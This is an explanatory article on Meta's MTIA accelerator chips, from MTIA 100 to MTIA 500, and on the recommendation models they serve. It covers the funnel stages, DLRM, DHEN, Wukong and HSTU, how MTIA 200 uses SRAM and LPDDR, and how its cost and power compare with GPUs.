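# Ranking, recommendation and generative AI workloads on Meta's MTIA chips

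## Meta's AI workloads and the four chips announced in March 2026

The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) is a family of AI chips that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, designs with the chip company Broadcom for its own data centres. Meta unveiled the first generation in May 2023 and the second in April 2024, and built both to run the models that choose posts and ads for its users. On 11 March 2026 it announced four more generations, MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500. As a group, these are designed to train those models as well as run them, and to run generative AI.

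MTIA stands for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, but Meta built the first chip mainly for inference, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta details five-nanometer MTIA chip for accelerating AI inference workloads* (2024) noted. MTIA 300 was the first of the chips to support training.

### Training, inference and two kinds of model

A machine learning model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training means finding good values for the parameters. The computer runs the model on an example, measures the error in the output, works out how a small change to each parameter would have reduced that error, and adjusts the parameters. It repeats this for a vast number of examples, usually on many chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging their results.

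Inference, or serving, comes after training. The model answers requests while its parameters stay fixed. Each answer takes far less arithmetic than a training step, but requests arrive continuously and each has a deadline. For one of Meta's five most important recommendation models, 99 out of 100 answers must arrive within a tenth of a second, according to Coburn, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta’s Second Generation AI Chip*.

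Meta runs two broad kinds of AI model. Recommendation models select or order posts, videos or ads for a user, which Meta calls "ranking and recommendation", or R&R. Generative models produce new content, such as text or images. These include large language models, which write their output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Meta has used Llama, its own family of large language models, for features like writing ad copy and making images for advertisers.

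Coburn and colleagues sort Meta's AI workloads into four categories: recommendation training, recommendation inference, generative AI training and generative AI inference. In 2025, recommendation models still accounted for most of Meta's inference.

The four workloads strain different parts of a chip. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) explains that traffic between chips is the bottleneck when Meta trains a recommendation model, because lookup tables can hold over 99% of the parameters and have to be spread across many machines. Training a large language model requires a huge amount of arithmetic, while serving one depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory. The demands of serving recommendations vary, because some models need about a hundred times as much arithmetic per input as others. A chip that suited all four workloads equally well would have expensive parts that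 sat idle during most of them.

### Arithmetic speed, memory and precision

Engineers measure a chip's arithmetic speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. MTIA 100, the first generation, peaks at about 51 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, and MTIA 200, the second, at 177 trillion. Chip papers also use the abbreviation for the number of operations a model needs to process one input, which is better called operations per sample. At a billion operations per sample, near the top of the range for the models Meta has put on MTIA 200, the chip could in theory score 177,000 candidate posts or ads a second.

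It gets close to that only if the numbers arrive from memory in time. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read or write each second, and it varies a great deal with the type of memory:

- SRAM sits on the chip itself. It responds fastest, but it takes up costly chip area, so there is never much of it. MTIA 200 has 256 megabytes, which it can read at 2.7 terabytes a second.
- LPDDR is cheap, low-power memory beside the chip. MTIA 200 can have up to 128 gigabytes, but reads it at only about 205 gigabytes a second, a thirteenth of the SRAM's speed.
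- HBM, high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacked memory dies inside the chip's package. It is expensive. MTIA 300 has 216 gigabytes and reads it at 6.1 terabytes a second, some thirty times the speed of MTIA 200's LPDDR.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can run a language model, because the chip has to read essentially all the model's parameters to produce each token. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Reading that from MTIA 200's LPDDR memory takes about 68 milliseconds, which is over Meta's limit of 60. Coburn and colleagues tested a Llama model of this size and found that the chip missed the deadline even though it had computing capacity to spare. Meta had left HBM out of MTIA 200 to save money and power, which suited recommendation models but not chatbots. All four of the newer chips include HBM.

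The other way to reduce the data traffic is to lower the precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses for each value. Halving the precision halves the data to move and often doubles the arithmetic speed. MTIA 100, for example, does 51 trillion operations a second with 16-bit values and 102 trillion with 8-bit ones. Lower precision also increases rounding error, since four bits can distinguish only sixteen values. The MX8 and MX4 formats reduce this error by giving each block of 8-bit or 4-bit values a shared scaling factor, so the bits for each value only need to describe its size relative to the others in the block. How much rounding a model can tolerate has to be tested, and Meta kept most of its recommendation models on MTIA 200 at 16 bits.

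### From MTIA 100 to MTIA 500

Meta began with recommendation because it made up most of the company's AI workload. It designed MTIA 100 in 2020 after finding that graphics processing units (GPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most AI, "were not always optimal" for running its recommendation models at the efficiency it needed (Meta, 2023). Coburn and colleagues describe that first generation as experimental. MTIA 200 was the first to be widely used. By April 2024 it was serving models in production, including those that rank ads on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI* (2024). Older papers use the chips' original names, MTIA 1 (or v1) and MTIA 2i.

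Meta announced the plan in March 2026 in a long technical post, *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), and a shorter newsroom article. Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to diversify its hardware supply, depend less on outside chipmakers and cut costs. Demand for inference was a more immediate reason for the choice of workload. "We see inference demand exploding at the moment," Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice-president of engineering, said in an interview on the day of the announcement, according to LexisNexis' *Meta unveils plans for batch of in-house AI chips* (2026).

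The table sets out the whole family as it stood on the day of the announcement.

| Chip | Intended workload | Status in March 2026 | Planned deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | Recommendation inference | Experimental first generation, since succeeded by MTIA 200 | None outstanding |
| MTIA 200 | Recommendation inference | In production at scale | In production by April 2024 |
| MTIA 300 | Recommendation training | In production | Already deployed |
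| MTIA 400 | General: generative AI and recommendation | Laboratory tests finished, on the way to data centres | 2026 or 2027, with no more exact date |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | In development | Mass deployment in early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | In development | Mass deployment in 2027 |

Meta wrote in the newsroom article that it deploys "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips for inference, on ads and on organic content (posts that nobody has paid to promote). Meta gave no breakdown by generation, but the table suggests that most of these were the older MTIA 200 rather than the four new chips. MTIA 100 was an experiment, MTIA 300 was for training, and MTIA 400 had only just finished its laboratory tests. Meta had tried language models such as Llama on MTIA, but the large-scale production use it reported was recommendation inference.

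MTIA 300 was also "in production", but in its case this meant training recommendation models in Meta's data centres. The announcement does not mention the chip being used to serve the results to users.

Meta wrote that the three later chips, MTIA 400, 450 and 500, will be capable of handling all workloads, but that it will use them primarily for generative AI inference "in the near future and into 2027". The specification table reproduced in The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* gives the workload focus of MTIA 400 as "General" and that of the other two as generative AI inference. It does not list training generative models as a focus for any chip. Meta says the new generations can support such training "as needed" and "lay the groundwork" for it, which is much weaker than a plan to do it.

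Some press reports number the generations from MTIA 300, so they call MTIA 450 Meta's "third-generation" chip, although it is the fifth in the family. Others use code names, which *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips* lists as Iris for MTIA 400, Arke for MTIA 450 and Astrid for MTIA 500.

### A new chip every six months

Meta's four chips follow one another unusually quickly because the company has limited confidence in its forecasts of how AI models will change. Engineers design a chip for the models they expect, but those models may have changed substantially by the time the hardware reaches production, often two years later.

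MTIA 200 had enough slack to absorb large changes in recommendation models, but not a shift to large language models. Two of Meta's newer recommendation designs, DHEN and HSTU, appeared after engineers had frozen the chip's design, and both ran on it. During the eight months that engineers spent bringing one major ad model to MTIA 200, others at Meta kept improving the model, and its workload rose from 140 million to 940 million operations per sample. But Meta had designed the chip before ChatGPT set off the boom in large language models, and by the time MTIA 200 was in wide use, it could not serve those models fast enough.

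Meta has responded by developing its chips in smaller steps and releasing a new one roughly every six months, compared with what it says is an industry norm of one to two years. It can do this because it reuses parts of its designs. Each new chip is assembled from chiplets, separate pieces of silicon in one package, and Meta can replace one without redesigning the rest. MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet, two networking chiplets and stacks of HBM. MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets. MTIA 500 has four smaller compute chiplets arranged in a square, and an extra chiplet that connects the package to the host computer. Meta can also choose the cheapest suitable manufacturing process for each chiplet, so the networking parts need not use the same costly process as the compute parts.

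The reuse continues outside the package. MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share the same chassis, rack and network, so a new generation can go into the space prepared for the last one. "The same space" does not mean the same electricity, though. The specifications in The Decoder put a module at 1,200 watts for MTIA 400 and 1,700 for MTIA 500. With 72 modules to a rack, the accelerators alone go from about 86 kilowatts to about 122. A data centre that has room for the newer rack still has to find the power and cooling for it. (MTIA 100 drew about 25 watts.)

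If a chip still takes two years from first projections to production, a company that releases one every six months has about four in development at any time, the same number Meta announced. The six-month schedule does not by itself make any one chip arrive sooner, but each design can start from more recent evidence than the one before, and a late change may need only a new chiplet. The changes from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500 seem to reflect such corrections. Meta first designed MTIA 300 around recommendation models, then doubled the compute chiplets for MTIA 400 as generative AI grew rapidly, then doubled the memory bandwidth for MTIA 450 when it expected serving to become the main demand.

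Meta also hedges by designing MTIA 450 and 500 for generative inference first and treating other workloads as secondary uses. Chipmakers generally build their leading GPUs for the most demanding job, training large generative models, and customers then use the same chips for everything else, often at a higher cost than the work requires. If demand for inference grows as Meta expects, it will have cheaper chips for that work, and if the forecast is wrong, it can still use them for other workloads, though less effectively.

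In March 2026 the six-month pace was still mostly a plan, since only one of the four chips was in use. News since then has mostly fitted that plan. *Meta to roll out custom AI chips in September* (The News International, 2026) relayed a July Reuters report on an internal memo, which said that production of Iris, meaning manufacturing rather than data-centre use, would start in September. The first twelve MTIA 450 chips reached Meta on 1 September. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *Meta’s New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027*, their performance was within 2% to 3% of what simulations had predicted, and Meta now plans to deploy the chip in the first half of 2027, a slightly looser target than the "early 2027" it originally announced. In *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, 杨 reported that in mid-September the MTIA 500 design was about a month from completion and the chip was expected in data centres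 by the end of 2027, towards the end of its original range.

The date for MTIA 450 looks achievable, judging by MTIA 200. Meta took less than nine months to get that chip from first silicon to production models in 16 regions (Meta, 2024), and nine months from 1 September 2026 is the beginning of June 2027. But MTIA 200 was a 90-watt chip that ran software Meta had already written for its predecessor, while MTIA 450 is a 1,400-watt module for a different kind of model. Song said in September that it still needed months of debugging and tuning.

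## What ranking and recommendation models compute

When someone opens Instagram, Meta's servers have to pick a few posts and ads from millions of candidates in a fraction of a second. Running the company's best model on every candidate would be far too slow and expensive, so the servers run a series of models, called a funnel. The first model uses little compute and discards most of the candidates, and later stages narrow the list until an elaborate model scores the few that remain.

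### From a million candidates to a hundred

Coburn and colleagues describe a three-stage funnel. Retrieval models go through millions of candidates and keep between 10,000 and 100,000. Early-stage ranking cuts these to a few hundred. Late-stage ranking scores those more carefully, and the user sees the highest-scoring ones.

The table gives their typical figures for each stage. The last column multiplies the number of candidates by the operations that each one needs.

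| Stage | Candidates | Model size | Operations per candidate | Operations per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 million | 50–100 GB | 1–10 million | 1–10 trillion |
| Early-stage ranking | 10,000 | 100–300 GB | 10–100 million | 100 billion–1 trillion |
| Late-stage ranking | 100 | 100–300 GB | 200 million–2 billion | 20–200 billion |

A late-stage model does 20 to 2,000 times as much arithmetic per candidate as a retrieval model, but retrieval has 10,000 times as many candidates. Retrieval can therefore take 5 to 500 times as much arithmetic in total. This estimate is illustrative, since it combines ranges for separate models instead of measuring a single request. It also assumes that a model starts from scratch for every candidate, and Meta's newer models avoid much of that repetition.

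### Inside a DLRM

*Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes DLRM, which became the standard design. The model takes facts about a user and a candidate and outputs the probability of an event such as a click. Some of these facts are identifiers, such as a post's ID number or the user's city, and others are quantities, such as the user's age or how often they have clicked on similar ads.

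The numeric value of an identifier, such as a post's ID, has no meaning as a quantity, so the model converts each identifier into a list of numbers by looking it up in an embedding table, which has a row for every identifier. Training adjusts the rows, so posts that appeal to the same people tend to end up with similar rows. If a feature has many values, such as the last 50 posts a user liked, the model reads a row for each and usually adds the rows together. Mathematically, a lookup multiplies the whole table by a vector with a single one and zeros everywhere else, but the chip just reads the row, which takes almost no arithmetic.

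The quantities go through a multilayer perceptron, a stack of dense layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The output has the same length as a row of an embedding table, so the model can process both kinds of input the same way.

Next, the model compares the lists in pairs. For each pair, it multiplies the two first numbers together, then the two second numbers, and so on, and adds up the results. This sum, the dot product, is large when the two lists match, as they might for a keen cyclist and a video about bicycles. A public dataset from the advertising company Criteo has 26 categorical features and 13 numerical ones. Each categorical feature has its own list and the numerical features share one, which makes 27 lists and 351 pairs. *Wukong* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used an internal Meta dataset with 720 features,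 which would make about 259,000 pairs if each feature had its own list.

Finally, a second multilayer perceptron combines the dot products and the processed quantities into a single number, x. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns x into a predicted probability between 0 and 1. Meta's ranking models usually predict several actions at once, such as a like and a completed view.

The embedding tables and dense layers of a DLRM put very different loads on a chip. The tables make up about 90% of the size of Meta's models, but a request reads only a few rows of each table, scattered across memory. The dense layers are small by comparison but do most of the arithmetic.

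### What limits each stage

Retrieval models do so little computation on each candidate that the chip can easily run out of data to process. MTIA 200 exchanges data with its host computer at 32 gigabytes a second. At its peak arithmetic speed, it could score nearly 18 million candidates a second with a model that needs 10 million operations for each, but the link could then deliver only about 1,800 bytes per candidate. For a late-stage model that needs a billion operations, it could deliver a hundred times as much per candidate. *Next Gen MTIA* (Maddury, Kansal and Wu, 2024) notes that sending large batches of embedding-table positions over this link slowed the lookups, so Meta built circuits into the chip to decompress the data as it arrives. The host also has to prepare the inputs, and for retrieval it must process the embeddings of both users and ads on one machine, which strains the memory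 of the host, the accelerator or both.

Memory bandwidth is usually the bottleneck in early-stage ranking. A chip runs a dense layer efficiently only if it uses each parameter many times after fetching it, so engineers process a large batch of candidates together. But each candidate has its own intermediate results, so a larger batch means more data to write to memory and read back. The models do too little arithmetic per candidate to keep the chip busy while that data moves.

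Late-stage ranking has enough arithmetic to keep the chip busy, but it is hard to finish on time. The hundred or so candidates for one user make a small batch. A server can combine several users' requests into a larger batch, but the first users then have to wait while it fills, and the whole answer is due within about a tenth of a second. Late-stage models at Meta also vary more than sixtyfold in size and complexity, so no single setting suits them all.

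### DHEN and Wukong

For years, companies enlarged their recommendation models mainly by adding to the embedding tables, until some models had trillions of parameters. Zhang and colleagues proposed expanding the dense part of the model instead. They argued that bigger tables represent each identifier in more detail but do not help the model capture how features affect one another, and that new accelerators improve mainly in arithmetic speed, which table lookups cannot use.

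DLRM explicitly combines features two at a time. Naumov and colleagues argued that larger combinations might not be worth the extra computation and memory. But some habits involve more than two features. For example, someone may watch long cooking videos only at weekends.

*DHEN* (2022), short for Deep and Hierarchical Ensemble Network, was an early sign that larger combinations could improve predictions. Its designers had found that different methods of combining features worked best on different datasets. Each DHEN layer therefore runs several methods and merges their results, which the next layer combines again. On a large click-prediction dataset, DHEN improved normalized entropy by up to 0.27% over an advanced DLRM. Normalized entropy compares the model's error with the error from always predicting the average click rate. Small changes in it matter at Meta's scale. In *Actions Speak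 Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) treat a fall of 0.001 as significant because it generally improves the main product metrics by 0.5%.

Wukong uses a simpler building block. Each layer takes dot products between pairs of lists, turns the results into new lists, and passes these on together with a compressed copy of its own input. The next layer pairs up lists that already describe pairs, so *i* layers cover combinations of up to 2<sup>i</sup> features. Three layers, for example, cover combinations of up to eight. Wukong also compresses the matrix of dot products without computing it in full. For *n* lists of length *d*, this reduces the work from roughly *n*²*d* to *nkd*, where *k* is much smaller than *n*.

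In tests on Meta's data, Wukong kept improving as its designers raised the arithmetic a hundredfold, to more than 100 billion operations per sample. Models in production used much less. A chart by Maddury and colleagues shows the size and complexity of Meta's inference models rising between 2020 and 2024, on a scale of up to 1.8 billion operations per sample. By 2025, DHEN and Wukong had brought the largest late-stage models to about 2 billion operations per sample.

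### HSTU and the user's history

When a DLRM sums the rows for 50 liked posts, it loses the order in which the user liked them. HSTU, the Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Unit that Zhai and colleagues developed at Meta, keeps that order by representing a user's history as a sequence that alternates between items and actions, such as a video, a like, another video, a skip. To rank a candidate, the model adds it to the end of the sequence and predicts the action that would follow. For retrieval, it predicts the next item that the user would respond to well. A language model predicts the next token of a text in much the same way.

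HSTU is a variant of the transformer, the design behind large language models. It relies on attention, an operation that compares each event in the user's history with earlier ones and draws most on those that are relevant. Standard attention converts relevance into shares that add up to 100%. Zhai and colleagues dropped this step because it hides how many relevant events there are. That number matters because a user who has watched ten videos about bicycles is probably more interested in bicycles than a user who has watched one.

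In a live test on Meta's users, the HSTU ranking model improved the main engagement measure by 12.4% over a DLRM that hundreds of people had refined for years. HSTU models also kept improving up to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the DLRMs stopped improving at about 200 billion.

These models need a lot of computation because the histories are long. Every event passes through every layer, whereas a DLRM might only read the event's row and add it to a total. Attention also compares events in pairs, so doubling the length of the history quadruples that part of the computation. A history of 8,192 events gives about 67 million pairs in each layer, or about half that if each event is compared only with earlier ones.

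Coburn and colleagues estimate that models like HSTU need 10 to 100 times as much computation per request as the most demanding conventional models. Their figures for Meta's own HSTU models are 10 billion operations per request for a one-terabyte retrieval model and 80 billion for a two-terabyte ranking model. These figures are hard to reconcile with the estimate if it compares whole requests, because a conventional late-stage model would use 20 to 200 billion operations to score 100 candidates. But 80 billion is 40 times the 2 billion operations that the most demanding conventional model uses per candidate, so the estimate may compare one pass over a user's history with the scoring of one candidate.

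The retrieval figure of 10 billion operations is even smaller, although that model searches hundreds of millions of candidates. Dividing 10 billion operations among 100 million candidates would leave 100 for each, too few to compare two long lists of numbers. The figure probably covers reading the user's history, after which a fast search method can find the closest matches without checking every item.

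HSTU would require too much computation for ranking if it had to process the user's history again for each candidate. Zhai and colleagues avoided this with an algorithm called M-FALCON, which attaches a group of candidates to one history and scores them in a single pass. It also stores intermediate results from the history to reuse with the next group. With M-FALCON and a faster form of attention, a model 285 times as complex as the DLRM it replaced achieved 1.5 times the DLRM's throughput when scoring 1,024 candidates, and about three times when scoring 16,384.

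*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a successor, ULTRA-HSTU, which Meta runs in production with 18 layers of attention over histories of 16,000 events. Lengthening histories from 8,192 events to 16,000 would nearly quadruple the number of pairs, so the designers made attention partly local and made other savings. They report that, as the model scaled up, inference became 21 times as efficient.

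### Computing the user's side once

Most ranking models combine user and candidate information in their early layers, because this predicts behaviour better. After that, every intermediate result depends on the candidate, so the model has to recompute it for each one. The traditional alternative is a "two-tower" model, which processes user and candidate separately and compares them only at the end. It takes little enough computation to use for retrieval, but it misses many of the interactions between user and candidate that ranking depends on.

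*ROCS* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a compromise that Meta has deployed for both ads and unpaid posts. The candidate's side of the model can use results from the user's side at every layer, but no information flows the other way, so the results from the user's side can be reused for every candidate. If the user's side takes C<sub>R</sub> operations and the candidate's side takes C<sub>C</sub> per candidate, scoring N candidates takes C<sub>C</sub> + C<sub>R</sub>/N operations per candidate on average.

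Extra work on the user's side then adds very little computation per candidate. In one test on public data, Chen and colleagues enlarged the user's side until it took 11.58 units of computation, against 1.34 for each candidate. Over 100 candidates, the total averages 1.46 units per candidate, slightly less than the original model's 1.49, and the predictions were slightly better. A model that adopts the constraint without being enlarged usually becomes a little less accurate.

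On production traffic served by Nvidia H100 GPUs, the method raised throughput by 196% for ads retrieval, which has about 10,000 candidates per request. It raised throughput by 62% for ranking ads and 47% for ranking unpaid posts, each with about 100 candidates. As more of the computation moves to the user's side, "operations per sample" becomes a less useful measure of a model, because it depends on how many candidates share that computation.

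### How close recommendation has come to generative AI

By 2026, Meta's largest recommendation models needed about as much arithmetic per candidate as a language model needs per token. Chen and colleagues put ads ranking at around 10 billion operations per candidate, several times the 2 billion at the top of the 2025 range. A language model with seven billion parameters takes about 14 billion per token, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. Meta (2026) puts the complexity of its Adaptive Ranking Model at around 10 billion operations per token, similar to that of leading language models. Meta began using the model for Instagram ads in late 2025 and says that ad conversions among targeted users rose by 3%.

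This growth also changes how computation is divided among the stages of the funnel. Ads ranking takes about a trillion operations, for around 100 candidates at 10 billion operations each. Ads retrieval takes about the same, for around 10,000 candidates at 100 million each. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a "retrieval" model with 10,000 candidates looks more like early-stage ranking in the 2025 figures. Still, late-stage ads ranking is no longer the small share of the computation that it was in those figures.

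Models will probably get larger if the gains from scaling continue. In *Kunlun*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ads models at 6, 60 and 180 billion operations per sample. Their design, also called Kunlun, combines attention over a user's history with Wukong layers for the other features. Its advantage over Wukong alone grew from 0.31% at the smallest size to 0.79% at the largest. Meta now uses Kunlun in major ads models.

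Ranking and recommendation models still differ from generative AI in several ways. Language models write token by token, but *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) found that HSTU was the only model in its comparison that did not generate output step by step. Its work is closer to a chatbot's reading of a prompt than to its writing of a reply. The chip can use each parameter for a whole batch of events and candidates, so memory bandwidth is less of a constraint than when generating text. However, the Adaptive Ranking Model has a deadline of about 100 milliseconds, while people will wait seconds for a chatbot.

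Recommendation models also use less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than language models do. Hou and colleagues put them at 3% to 15% of a GPU's peak speed, compared with 40% to 60% for language models. The range for language models is typical of training, and chips usually reach a much smaller share of their peak when generating text. Recommendation models run far below peak because of short embedding rows, irregular data and operations that wait on memory. Better design can recover much of the lost speed. Kunlun reached 37% of peak on Nvidia's B200 GPUs, up from 17%, and Meta reports 35% for the Adaptive Ranking Model.

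Meta's researchers disagree about how far the models should converge. Zhai and colleagues argued that a long enough user history could replace hand-built numerical features, such as a user's past click rate on a topic. Hou and colleagues say that ads models still need hundreds or thousands of features from outside the history, and that handling them badly can make predictions much worse. They left HSTU out of their comparison because it was designed for a different setting, so their results do not settle the question. Histories may be enough for only some kinds of recommendation.

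The most lasting difference is probably in the embedding tables. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, while a recommendation model may have billions of identifiers, and the set changes constantly as people post. At 512 two-byte numbers per row, a table for 100,000 tokens takes up about 100 megabytes, and one for 10 billion identifiers about 10 terabytes. Engineers shrink the tables by removing unused rows and letting several features share one table. Even so, the embeddings of the Adaptive Ranking Model approach a terabyte, more than any single GPU can hold, so Meta splits the tables across several GPUs to serve the model.

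## Serving recommendation models on MTIA 200

Meta matched MTIA 200's memory, which includes no HBM, to the two parts of a recommendation model. The embedding tables sit in LPDDR, with a bandwidth of about 205 gigabytes a second. The dense layers work mainly from the 256 megabytes of SRAM, with a bandwidth of 2.7 terabytes a second.

Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 200 cut total cost of ownership, the cost of buying hardware and running it over its life, by an average of 44% compared with GPUs. This average is for the models Meta had launched on the chip. MTIA 200 needed about as much power as GPUs for the same work, so the saving seems to have come from cheaper hardware.

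### Keeping data in SRAM

The SRAM is tiny compared with the models, so it helps only if the chip can use the same data many times. Dense layers allow this because they use each parameter for every candidate in a batch, in one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so each byte the chip reads supports one operation per candidate. To reach its peak of 177 trillion operations a second, MTIA 200 needs a batch of about 860 candidates if it reads the parameters from LPDDR, or about 66 if it reads them from SRAM.

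Intermediate results, called activations, grow with the batch size. Engineers therefore look for a batch large enough to make good use of each parameter but small enough for the activations to fit in SRAM.

Meta's tuning software divides the SRAM, in steps of 32 megabytes, between scratch memory, which software controls, and a cache, which the hardware manages. It first sets aside enough scratch memory for all the activations and leaves the rest as a cache, mainly for parameters. Activations get priority because the model reuses the same space for them throughout its run. Evicting them would also mean writing them to LPDDR, whereas parameters don't change during inference, so the chip can discard its copy and read them again later.

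Engineers also shrink the activations by fusing several operations into one small program. The chip has a grid of 64 processing elements, each with 384 kilobytes of its own memory, and a fused operation can keep its intermediate results there instead of sending them back to the shared SRAM. One common fusion sped up some models by up to 15%.

With these methods, SRAM serves more than 95% of the dense layers' data accesses. Embedding lookups are scattered across huge tables, but SRAM still serves 40% to 60% of them, probably because popular posts and common features recur often.

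If the chip read from one memory at a time, it would average about 1.7 terabytes a second at a 95% hit rate and less than 0.4 at 50%. Even at 95%, the 5% of reads that go to LPDDR would take about two-fifths of the time. The chip hides some of this delay by fetching data from LPDDR in advance. Lookups also take a smaller share of the running time as models grow.

Some layers are so large that reading their parameters from LPDDR takes longer than the arithmetic, so the delay cannot be fully hidden. Coburn and colleagues give the example of a layer with 109 megabytes of parameters and a batch of 512. Reading the parameters takes at least 0.53 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take about 0.32 milliseconds at peak speed. A larger batch would use each parameter more often, but its activations might not fit. Engineers instead fetched the parameters in advance and sent each one to a whole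 column of processing elements at once. This improved latency by 45% and used over 95% of the LPDDR's bandwidth, which left little more to gain without faster memory.

Tests of the chip's clock speed also suggest that memory limits its performance. After testing about 3,000 chips, Meta raised the frequency from 1.1 to 1.35 gigahertz, or 23%, with almost no increase in failures, but the throughput of complete models rose by only 5% to 20%.

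Two other features could in principle double the chip's arithmetic speed but have been little used. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of the matrix unit, but converting values to and from 8 bits reduces the speedup to about 1.6 times for large layers. Only a few layers are large enough to benefit, so a whole model often runs just a few percent faster. The chip can also skip half the parameters in a layer if they are zero, but forcing that many to zero made recommendations less accurate.

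### Tuning a major ads model

One of Meta's five most important recommendation models, which brings in a significant percentage of its advertising revenue, initially delivered 50% of the performance per unit cost on MTIA 200 that Meta got from GPUs. By the model's launch eight months later, it had reached 180% of the GPU level, even though its complexity had risen from 140 to 940 million operations per sample.

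Much of the improvement came from reorganising the computation. Engineers grouped the model's hundreds of small steps that rescale values between layers, so the chip spent less time starting them. They also chose the fastest version of the matrix multiplication for each layer's shape, which halved the latency of the dense part of the model. The model had been copying the user's data for every candidate at the start, although its early layers now needed only one copy. Copying the data later raised throughput by 17%.

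Engineers also changed the order in which the chip handled requests. The model split each request into embedding lookups and a dense computation that used the results. When several requests overlapped, the chip sometimes ran the lookups for a second request before the dense computation for the first, which delayed the first. Engineers halved the number of lookup jobs by merging two types of lookup. This reduced the time within which 99% of requests finished from 99 milliseconds to 86, although the jobs ran no faster. Because the limit was 100 milliseconds, the reduction left room for each chip to take on more traffic.

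Engineers also changed the model to suit the chip. One proposed improvement would have tripled the embedding data going into the dense layers. On MTIA 200 it cut throughput by 90%, because the activations no longer fit in SRAM and the chip had to fetch them from LPDDR. Engineers rejected the change and instead added two more DHEN layers, which improved the predictions by a similar amount while the activations still fit in SRAM.

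That decision makes the 180% harder to interpret. The rejected change would probably have slowed a GPU with HBM much less, so Meta compared the two chips on a model shaped partly around MTIA 200. Coburn and colleagues also do not report how much tuning the GPU version received during those eight months. But Meta had originally optimised its models for GPUs, so the first result of 50% probably understated what MTIA 200 could do.

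### Comparing MTIA 200 with GPUs

Meta can serve the same trained model on MTIA or GPU servers, so it split live traffic between the two. It put both kinds of server in the same data-centre regions so that they received similar requests. It then compared ad revenue, latency, throughput, error rates, prediction accuracy and the distribution of predictions.

Coburn and colleagues conclude that MTIA 200 met its latency targets and that the models' quality was comparable. They do not publish the revenue or accuracy results, or the amount of traffic in the tests. Those numbers would be useful because Meta's researchers treat a change of 0.001 in normalized entropy as significant. Still, a test with real users is much better evidence than a laboratory benchmark, and Meta had a strong financial reason not to use a chip that made its ads worse.

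The paper compares the efficiency of nine production models on MTIA 200 with a GPU baseline. A score of *r* means that MTIA 200 does *r* times as much work per dollar as the GPU, so the same work costs 1/*r* as much. A score of 1.8, for example, means that the work costs 56% as much, a saving of 44%. The table applies this formula to the paper's figures.

| Model | Million operations per sample | Performance per unit cost | Saving on the same work | Performance per watt |
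|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC1 | 15 | 2.02 | 50% | 1.21 |
| LC2 | 50 | 1.52 | 34% | 0.91 |
| LC3 | 57 | 1.53 | 35% | 0.90 |
| LC4 | 91 | 1.68 | 40% | 1.01 |
| LC5 | 105 | 2.10 | 52% | 1.20 |
| HC1 | 480 | 1.80 | 44% | 1.06 |
| HC2 | 600 | 1.33 | 25% | 0.80 |
| HC3 | 940 | 1.70 | 41% | 1.02 |
| HC4 | 1,000 | 1.38 | 28% | 0.83 |

MTIA 200 was cheaper for every model, with savings ranging from 25% to 52%. The simple average of these savings is about 39%, lower than the 44% that Meta reports across its launched models. Meta's average may give more weight to the models that use the most hardware, or it may cover a different set of models. HC3 seems to be the ads model from the case study, since it has the same complexity and the same 2% advantage per watt, but its performance per unit cost is 1.7 in the chart and 180% in the text.

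On MTIA 200, the five simpler models averaged 1.77 times the GPU's performance per unit cost, and the four more complex ones averaged 1.55 times. According to TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, MTIA 100 had similarly performed well on smaller recommendation models compared with the alternatives, but worse on larger ones.

Complexity explains only part of the variation. LC1 runs in batches of about 4,000, while LC2, which is also simple, runs in batches of 512 and gains much less. HC1 needs little memory for its size, so it can use batches of about 2,000. HC2 needs extra work from the host computer, which slows it down.

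Meta's engineers also spent more time tuning models that mattered more to revenue or used more hardware, and HC1 got more attention than HC2 or HC4. The results for the most important models may therefore be better than a typical model would achieve without that effort. Meta has tried to close the gap with software that automatically chooses settings such as the batch size. Coburn and colleagues report that models tuned entirely this way have matched or beaten earlier hand-tuned models.

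### Lower costs without an energy saving

Across the nine models, MTIA 200's performance per watt averaged 0.99 times that of the GPUs, so it was no more energy-efficient overall. Its performance per watt was lower than the GPUs' on four models and clearly higher on only two. Coburn and colleagues explain that GPU makers have had much longer to optimise their chips' power use.

The ratio of each model's cost score to its power score is nearly constant, between 1.66 and 1.75, which would be unlikely if Meta had measured each model's electricity use. Meta probably assigned one fixed cost and one fixed power figure to each type of hardware, then divided each model's performance by each figure. If so, a GPU system cost about 1.7 times as much per watt as an MTIA system, and this difference produced the saving.

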